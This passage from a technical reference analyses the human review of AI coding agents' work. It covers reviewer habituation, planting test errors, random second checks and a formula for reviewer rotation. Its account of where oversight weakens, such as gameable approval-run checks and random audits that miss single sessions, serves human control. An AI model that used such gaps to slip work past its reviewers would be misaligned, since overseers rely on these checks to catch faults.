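All of these arrangements can fail if the readers make less effort because they know someone else is also checking. The standing reviewer may leave a doubtful function for the fresh reader to catch, while the fresh reader may assume that the standing reviewer must have checked it after months on the project.

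In the example, a careful standing reviewer and a newcomer together miss 24% of errors. If the standing reviewer's catch rate falls from 60% to 45% because a newcomer will also review the work, the pair misses 33%, the same as if the standing reviewer had reread the work alone. If each catches only 40%, the pair misses 38%, and the team has paid two people to do barely better than one careful reviewer, who misses 40%.

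Reviewers can also put in more effort when they expect a second reader, as the extra corrections by departing audit partners in China suggest. A team can try for the same effect by recording the first reader's comments before the second reader starts, then noting which errors each one missed. It should also give each reader specific things to cover.

A team may want to use AI reviewers as cheap second readers, and written instructions can make a large difference to how well they work. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors in recent scientific papers and measured how many each reviewer found. With the same model, tools and access to cited papers, a structured set of instructions raised one system's detection rate on astrophysics papers from 28.8% to 61.0%. But that system never fetched a cited paper to check a claim. Another system, which was required to fetch them, caught 46.7%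 of the planted citation errors in astrophysics, compared with 26.7% for the first. The requirement made no clear difference in machine learning, where the models probably knew the literature already. A team could likewise require its second reader, human or AI, to open the decision log instead of only making it available.

### Planting errors to test a reviewer

Some reviewers may get worse at catching errors after five weeks and others may not get worse at all, so a team can't tell from a calendar whether a particular reviewer needs help. It can find out by planting known errors in the agent's work and counting how many the reviewer catches. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* proposes this and suggests that a missed error could trigger a break, a rotation or retraining.

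One miss is too little to act on, because a reviewer who catches 60% of errors will miss any given one 40% of the time. The team could instead plant ten errors over ten weekly sessions and bring in a second reader if the reviewer catches three or fewer. This would happen about 5% of the time with a reviewer still catching 60%, and about 65% of the time with one who had slipped to 30%. The test is useful, but it takes ten weeks and still misses about a third of declines that serious.

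The planted errors also have to resemble real ones. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* graded its errors as subtle, clear or blatant, and spread twelve across three copies of each paper so that no copy had an unnatural number. The better AI reviewers caught more than half of the subtle errors, while the weakest missed most of the blatant ones, so a team that tested only with blatant errors would have learned little about the better reviewers. An AI model planted the errors and an automatic check screened them, which suggests a software team wouldn't need much human time to do the same.

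Errors that contradict a past decision are harder to plant because whoever plants them has to know the decision. If a team plants only self-contained faults, such as a page that crashes on a day without deliveries, a newcomer may score as well as the standing reviewer and appear to be an adequate replacement. The team also has to keep planted errors out of the real project. The safest method is to plant them in a copy of the pull request, so that the agent never builds on them and nobody has to remember to remove them.

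If two people review the same planted errors, the team can estimate the correlation between their misses. Suppose there are 40 errors, the standing reviewer catches 24, the newcomer catches 18, and both miss the same 10 (25%). The correlation is then about 0.12. But with only 40 errors, the true value could easily be 0 or 0.4, and the earlier table shows how different those two cases are.

Without planted errors, a team might estimate the total number of errors from the overlap between two readers, a method called capture-recapture after its use in counting animals. If the standing reviewer finds 12 errors and the newcomer finds 9, including 6 of the same ones, the newcomer has caught half of the errors the standing reviewer found. The team would then assume that 9 is half of the total and estimate 18 errors, close to the true 20. But when the standing reviewer rereads the work with r = 0.7,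 the two readings overlap so much that the method underestimates the total at about 14. Porter and colleagues had the opposite problem at Lucent and abandoned the method, partly because their inspectors often found no defects in common.

### Second checks after a run of approvals

*Habituation at the Gate* proposes a second check after many approvals in a row. This is easy to automate because approvals are already recorded, whereas planted errors take effort to prepare. But a run of approvals is weak evidence of inattention. If the agent works well and an alert reviewer rightly approves 95% of sessions, all of a given ten sessions will be approved about 60% of the time. If an inattentive reviewer approves 99%, the figure is about 90%. The check is better thought of as a limit on how much work can go through on one person's judgment.

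Scrutiny can also fall without producing a run. A reviewer who asks for a new variable name every few weeks, whether out of habit or to avoid a second reader, never triggers the check. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models* describes an older software inspection rule with the same problem. It sent a document for reinspection if the inspectors found too few defects for its size, which could tempt them to find just enough to pass. *A Comprehensive Evaluation* (2001) adds that comparing the number of defects with past averages is reliable only if the amount of error in the work stays roughly constant. An agent that receives a new model in week 15 breaks that condition, so fewer comments could then mean better code or a less careful reviewer.

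*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* proposes other signals that a team could add, such as review time that doesn't increase when the work gets more complex, or a reviewer who no longer asks for more information when more is at stake. It also warns that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, that managers could reuse the data to judge performance, and that people may change how they work just to improve their measurements. For example, a reviewer who knows that short reviews attract attention can leave the page open while doing something else.

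A random check is harder to game. If a second person reads one session in ten, chosen at random after the standing reviewer has approved it, the reviewer can't avoid the check by leaving a trivial comment, and a careful reviewer has no reason to feel singled out. Over 40 weeks, the second person would read about four sessions, which takes about 3 hours plus the time to learn the project. But a random check will probably miss any single bad session, so the team still needs a rule that always sends high-risk changes, such as those to billing, to a second person.

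## Calculating how long a reviewer should stay

When a team replaces a reviewer, the new one immediately needs hours to learn the project. If the same reviewer stays, their scrutiny may slip, and the team may later spend hours fixing the extra errors that get through. A team that can estimate both amounts can calculate the length of stay that minimizes their total. The calculation below is this reference's own illustration and uses assumed numbers.

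### The best term when scrutiny declines steadily

The calculation needs four numbers. A is how much longer a new reviewer needs to catch up than the previous reviewer would have needed. In the running example, A is 10.8 hours if 10% of project knowledge goes stale between sessions. The agent makes e errors per session (2 in the example). Each error the reviewer misses takes L more hours to deal with than it would have taken at the review (10 in the example). The share of errors missed rises by a with each further session the reviewer serves (0.01, or one percentage point, in the example).

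A reviewer who serves k sessions needs the A hours once, which is A/k per session. The share of errors missed is at its starting level in the first session and a(k − 1) higher in the last, so on average it is a(k − 1)/2 higher. The cost per session that depends on the term is therefore

A/k + eLa(k − 1)/2.

This leaves out everything that is the same for any term, such as the sessions themselves and the errors that even an alert reviewer misses. The slope of the cost is approximately −A/k² + eLa/2, and it is zero when

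k = √(2A/(eLa)).

In the running example, k = √(21.6/0.2) ≈ 10.4, so the best term is about 10 sessions. In 1913, Ford W. Harris derived a formula of the same form for how much stock a business should order at a time, given that each order has a fixed cost and larger orders cost more to store.

| Term (sessions) | Learning, hours per session | Extra missed errors, hours per session | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
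| 1 | 10.8 | 0 | 10.8 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| 40 | 0.3 | 3.9 | 4.2 |

Any term from 7 to 15 sessions comes within 10% of the minimum, so a team doesn't need to find the best term exactly. Very short terms are the worst choice. Over 40 weeks, four reviewers spend 32 more hours learning than one would, but they miss 12 fewer errors, which saves 120 hours.

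That saving depends on scrutiny declining steeply. A dedicated reviewer who misses 40% of errors at first, and one percentage point more each session, would miss 79% by week 40. Almost all teams would notice that, and scrutiny probably levels off before it gets so low.

### When scrutiny drops once or levels off

Restaurant inspectors in Florida lost most of their extra attention by their second visit. Suppose a reviewer's miss rate similarly jumps by s after the first session and then stays level. The cost per session becomes A/k + eLs(k − 1)/k, which is the same as

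eLs + (A − eLs)/k.

If A is larger than eLs, the cost keeps falling the longer the reviewer stays, so the team should never rotate. If A is smaller, the team should bring in a new reviewer every session. An intermediate length of stay is never best, because a reviewer is as inattentive after two sessions as after twenty.

With s = 0.15, eLs is 3 hours in the running example, well below 10.8, so the team should keep its reviewer. It should change reviewers every session only if the errors in a session would take more than 10.8/0.15 = 72 hours to deal with later, for instance two errors that take more than 36 hours each.

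Even s = 0.15 may be too high, because Florida's new inspectors reported about 15% more violations than returning ones, a relative difference rather than 15 percentage points. If a newcomer catches 60% of errors and a returning reviewer catches 60%/1.15 ≈ 52%, then s is about 0.08 and the switch comes at about 138 hours per session.

A gradual decline in scrutiny that levels off falls between these cases. If the miss rate rises by one point per session and stops at 15 points, ten-session terms are still best, at 2.0 hours per session versus 2.7 for one reviewer over 40 sessions. If it stops at 5 points, keeping one reviewer is better, at 1.2 hours versus 1.8 for ten-session terms. A team therefore needs to know both how fast and how far scrutiny falls.

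### Newcomers' extra misses and habituation to agents

The formula so far assumes that a newcomer who has studied the project catches as much in the first session as an experienced reviewer once did. Suppose newcomers miss 10 points more in their first session. With 20 hours at stake, this adds 2 hours to each change of reviewer, so A becomes 12.8 and the best term rises to about 11 sessions. At Microsoft, reviewers' comments on a file became more useful over roughly their first five reviews of it. If the gap closes that slowly, from 10 points to 8, 6, 4 and 2, it adds 6 hours instead of 2, and the best term is 13 sessions.

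The formula also assumes that changing reviewers removes the whole decline, which it won't if the replacement is already habituated to agents. If changing projects resets only a quarter of the decline, then only 0.0025 of the 0.01 depends on the term, and the best term doubles to about 21 sessions.

The benefit of changing reviewers shrinks even more than the reviewer's term grows. Changing reviewers once, halfway through the 40 weeks, now saves about 9 hours in total. The other three quarters of the decline takes about 117 hours over the project, whichever of these people reviews.

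### How the answer varies between projects

The table uses the basic formula, without these corrections. The last column compares the best term with one reviewer for all 40 sessions.

| Case | Extra hours per newcomer (A) | Hours at stake per session (eL) | Rise in miss rate per session (a) | Best term (sessions) | Hours saved over 40 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 10.8 | 20 | 0.01 | 10 | 88 |
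| Takes 3 hours to learn | 2.7 | 20 | 0.01 | 5 | 121 |
| Takes 48 hours to learn | 43.2 | 20 | 0.01 | 21 | 37 |
| Half of project knowledge goes stale each week | 6 | 20 | 0.01 | 8 | 104 |
| A missed error takes 1 hour | 10.8 | 2 | 0.01 | 33 | None |
| A missed error takes 100 hours | 10.8 | 200 | 0.01 | 3 | 1,347 |
| 48 hours to learn, 100 hours per missed error | 43.2 | 200 | 0.01 | 7 | 1,116 |
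| Scrutiny declines half as fast | 10.8 | 20 | 0.005 | 15 | 32 |
| Scrutiny declines a tenth as fast | 10.8 | 20 | 0.001 | 33 | None |

Because of the square root, an input has to change fourfold to double or halve the term. The hours saved vary far more than the term does. If the best term is 33 sessions, a 40-week project is better off keeping one reviewer throughout, since replacing the reviewer halfway would take 10.8 hours and save only 8.

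### What a missed error costs

The assumed 10 hours per missed error is probably too high for most faults. *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (2016) analyzed 47,376 defect records from 171 software projects, for which developers had logged the time taken to diagnose, fix and check each defect. Faults introduced during coding took a median of 10 minutes to resolve at code review and 16 minutes at acceptance testing, the last check before release. The slowest tenth took at least 35 minutes at review and at least 60 at acceptance testing. The study found no sign of the very large increases in resolution time that software textbooks often describe for faults found later.

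These projects were mostly small and short, and the records stop at release. In *What Makes Software Bugs Escape Testing?*, Cotroneo, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) compared about 7,100 defects that surfaced after release with as many from before it. Developers took a median of 14 days to close the pre-release defects, compared with 25 days for post-release defects in C and C++ projects and 28 days in Java projects. These are calendar days and may include time when nobody was working on the issue, so they don't convert into working hours. The post-release defects involved few extra people, and Cotroneo and colleagues suggest that most of the difficulty lies in reconstructing the context of the code. A reviewer who has followed the project for months might shorten that step.

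The figures for agents' code are also low. METR's *Research Update* (2025) estimates that a person would need an average of 42 minutes to make each of 15 agent-written pull requests fit to merge, or 26 minutes if the code already passed its tests. The agent used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now an old model. *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)* (2025) reports an average of 15 minutes of manual debugging per generated project that failed to run. Both figures are for faults that someone was already looking at, so faults that nobody has noticed would take at least as long.

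Agents also do much of the repair work. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) traced 263 fixes to merged pull requests that agents had written. The agent that wrote the original pull request opened 69.6% of the fixes, and people opened 27.4%. Someone still has to notice the fault and review the repair, but their share of the work may be small.

In the running example, rotation isn't worthwhile if a missed error takes an hour or less to fix. One change halfway through the project lowers the average miss rate by 10 percentage points. With 80 errors over 40 weeks, that means 8 fewer misses, so the change is worthwhile only if each miss takes more than 10.8/8 = 1.35 hours to fix. If changing projects resets only a quarter of the decline, the threshold is 5.4 hours. Ordinary coding faults seem to take less time than either threshold. Faults that do damage outside the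 code, such as the change of units that made the billing program undercharge customers, can easily take more.

Some losses build up without any single fault to repair. *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (2026) found that developers reversed AI-generated changes less often than human-written ones. But the computing resources used by functions written mostly by AI grew to about 1.31 times their starting level, compared with 1.25 times for mostly human-written functions. L doesn't include gradual losses like this, or the extra maintenance the study also describes.

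### How many errors a session contains

We can also check the assumption of two errors per session against data from Takerngsaksiri and colleagues. They followed 4,505 merged agent pull requests for 30 days and confirmed that 4.5% needed a later fix. At that rate, about 0.9 pull requests in a session of 20 will need a fix. If the reviewer missed 40% of the errors, the session contained 0.9/0.4 ≈ 2.3 errors, which is close to the assumed 2.

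The match is partly luck, because the 20 pull requests are an assumption. Many agent pull requests in open-source projects also get no recorded human review. If nobody had reviewed these, the 0.9 would be all the errors that surfaced, and the best term would be about 15 sessions instead of 10. Other faults take more than 30 days to appear, or never get a fix that researchers can trace.

Within the same projects, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' merged changes as for people's. At the company where output doubled, He and colleagues found no such difference. AI-written changes there were followed by more bug fixes within a week, but also by more new features, because their authors were busier in general. After allowing for this, the difference in bug fixes was 0.3 percentage points and could easily be due to chance. They call the result suggestive because they couldn't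 tell whether a later fix touched the same files.

A broader definition of an error gives a much higher count. METR (2026) found that maintainers would not merge about half of the agent pull requests that passed a benchmark's tests. Some of their objections were about code quality or the project's standards. A dedicated reviewer may be better at spotting such problems, but many would have a small L, so adding them to e may not raise the hours at stake by much.

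### How fast reviewers get worse

Nobody has measured the rise in missed errors per session, *a*, for people reviewing an agent's work over months. The nearest substitute is the rise in approval rate in *Habituation at the Gate*, from 30.1% in the first half of a person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. The midpoints of the two halves are about 8.5 reviews apart for someone with the median of 17 reviews, and about 14 apart for the mean of 29. The approval rate therefore rose by roughly 0.5 to 0.8 percentage points per review.

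If every extra approval were a missed error, and one review counted as one session, the best term would be 12 to 15 sessions. But approvals can rise without reviewers missing more errors, so this is only a rough guide.

Anthropic's experiment with professional testers measured catches, but only within one sitting. It is hard to say how many weekly sessions, with days of other work between them, would have the same effect as that one sitting.

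### Hours for learning and reviewing

The 12 hours for learning the project aren't based on direct measurement either. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) propose that independent auditors question an AI company's researchers about work they have accepted from AI. They say auditors would need the same introduction as new technical staff and should rotate, but they don't estimate how many hours the introduction would take. They suggest giving staff two months to regain an understanding of an important system after its expert leaves. A person who spent a tenth of their working time on this for two months would spend about 32 hours. If a new reviewer needed as long, A would be 28.8 and the best term would be 17 sessions.

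The formula doesn't include the length of a review session, because a session is assumed to take 3 hours whoever attends. Session length still affects whether rotating reviewers is practical. Researchers have at least timed people judging finished work. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals ranked two or more versions of work that would take an expert 7 hours on average, and each comparison took more than an hour. At that rate, checking one version took roughly a fourteenth to a seventh of the time needed to produce it. In *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026), three experts had 2 hours of training, then spent an average of 68 minutes per case comparing pairs of plans and code. Other time figures reflect the researchers' budget more than the task. *Remote Labor Index* (2025) told its evaluators to spend no more than 20 minutes on a project,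 and expects that limit to become too short as AI's work improves.

These graders judged separate pieces of work using complete instructions, which is easier than judging a change to a project with a history. Measurements of review time are also lacking for longer work. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) gives agents tasks that would take an expert 40 to 400 hours, but software checks the results. At GDPval's ratio, a person would need between 3 and 57 hours to review each task. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) let agents work for weeks on optimization and physical science, and estimated that a full review of the 53 resulting papers and proposals would take about 160 working days. They assumed three days per item and think this is more likely too low than too high.

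How thoroughly a person reads may matter as much as who reads. *The Cost and Benefits of Static Analysis During Development* (2020) describes an organization where developers checked their own code at over 700 lines an hour and found 14% of the defects present. Colleagues who then inspected it at just over 200 lines an hour found 68%. Both the readers and the speed differed, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the slower pace. Still, a team that skips one change of reviewer could give the existing reviewer an extra hour in each of the next ten or so sessions, an option the formula omits.

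Partial measurements exist for the number and cost of errors, but none exist for three other inputs: how long a newcomer needs to learn an agent's project, how fast a reviewer's catch rate falls from session to session, and how much changing projects restores it. Broader guidance also lacks this evidence. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) bases its advice about time pressure on a study of pathologists, and its advice about keeping skills on Bainbridge's 1983 article about industrial automation.

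### Rare severe errors

The formula uses an average for L, which hides the difference between many small faults and one disaster. Suppose a missed error loses the team one hour in 199 cases out of 200, and 2,000 hours in the other. The average is about 11 hours, so the best term is still about 10 sessions. But a 40-week project with 80 errors has only a one in three chance of including a severe one. Most teams that rotated would see no benefit, and might reasonably conclude that they had wasted 32 hours.

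A team also can't learn the average from its own records in a reasonable time. Bodkin and colleagues calculate that when 5% of the work fails, an auditor needs 45 randomly chosen checks for a 90% chance of finding at least one failure. By the same calculation, if one error in 200 is severe, a team would have to examine about 460 errors to have the same chance of finding a severe one, and it would take nearly six projects of this size to produce that many. Sending high-risk changes to a second person addresses severe errors more directly than shortening the reviewer's term on the whole project.

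### When reviewers are scarce

The formula also counts every hour equally, whether a person spends it learning a project or repairing a fault, and assumes a replacement is always available. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 69% of 202 developers agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with agents' code. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), 55% of 299 respondents said they handled colleagues' work they suspected was AI-generated, and they reported spending an average of 1.6 hours a week on it.

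When reviewers are this busy, an hour spent learning takes an hour away from reviewing elsewhere. If that hour counts as much as two hours of repair work, A is effectively 21.6 and the best term rises from 10 sessions to 15. This imbalance may well grow as agents take over more of the repairs. A team with several projects can also stagger its reviewer changes, since four in the same week, at 12 hours each, would take more than a full working week of reviewers' time.
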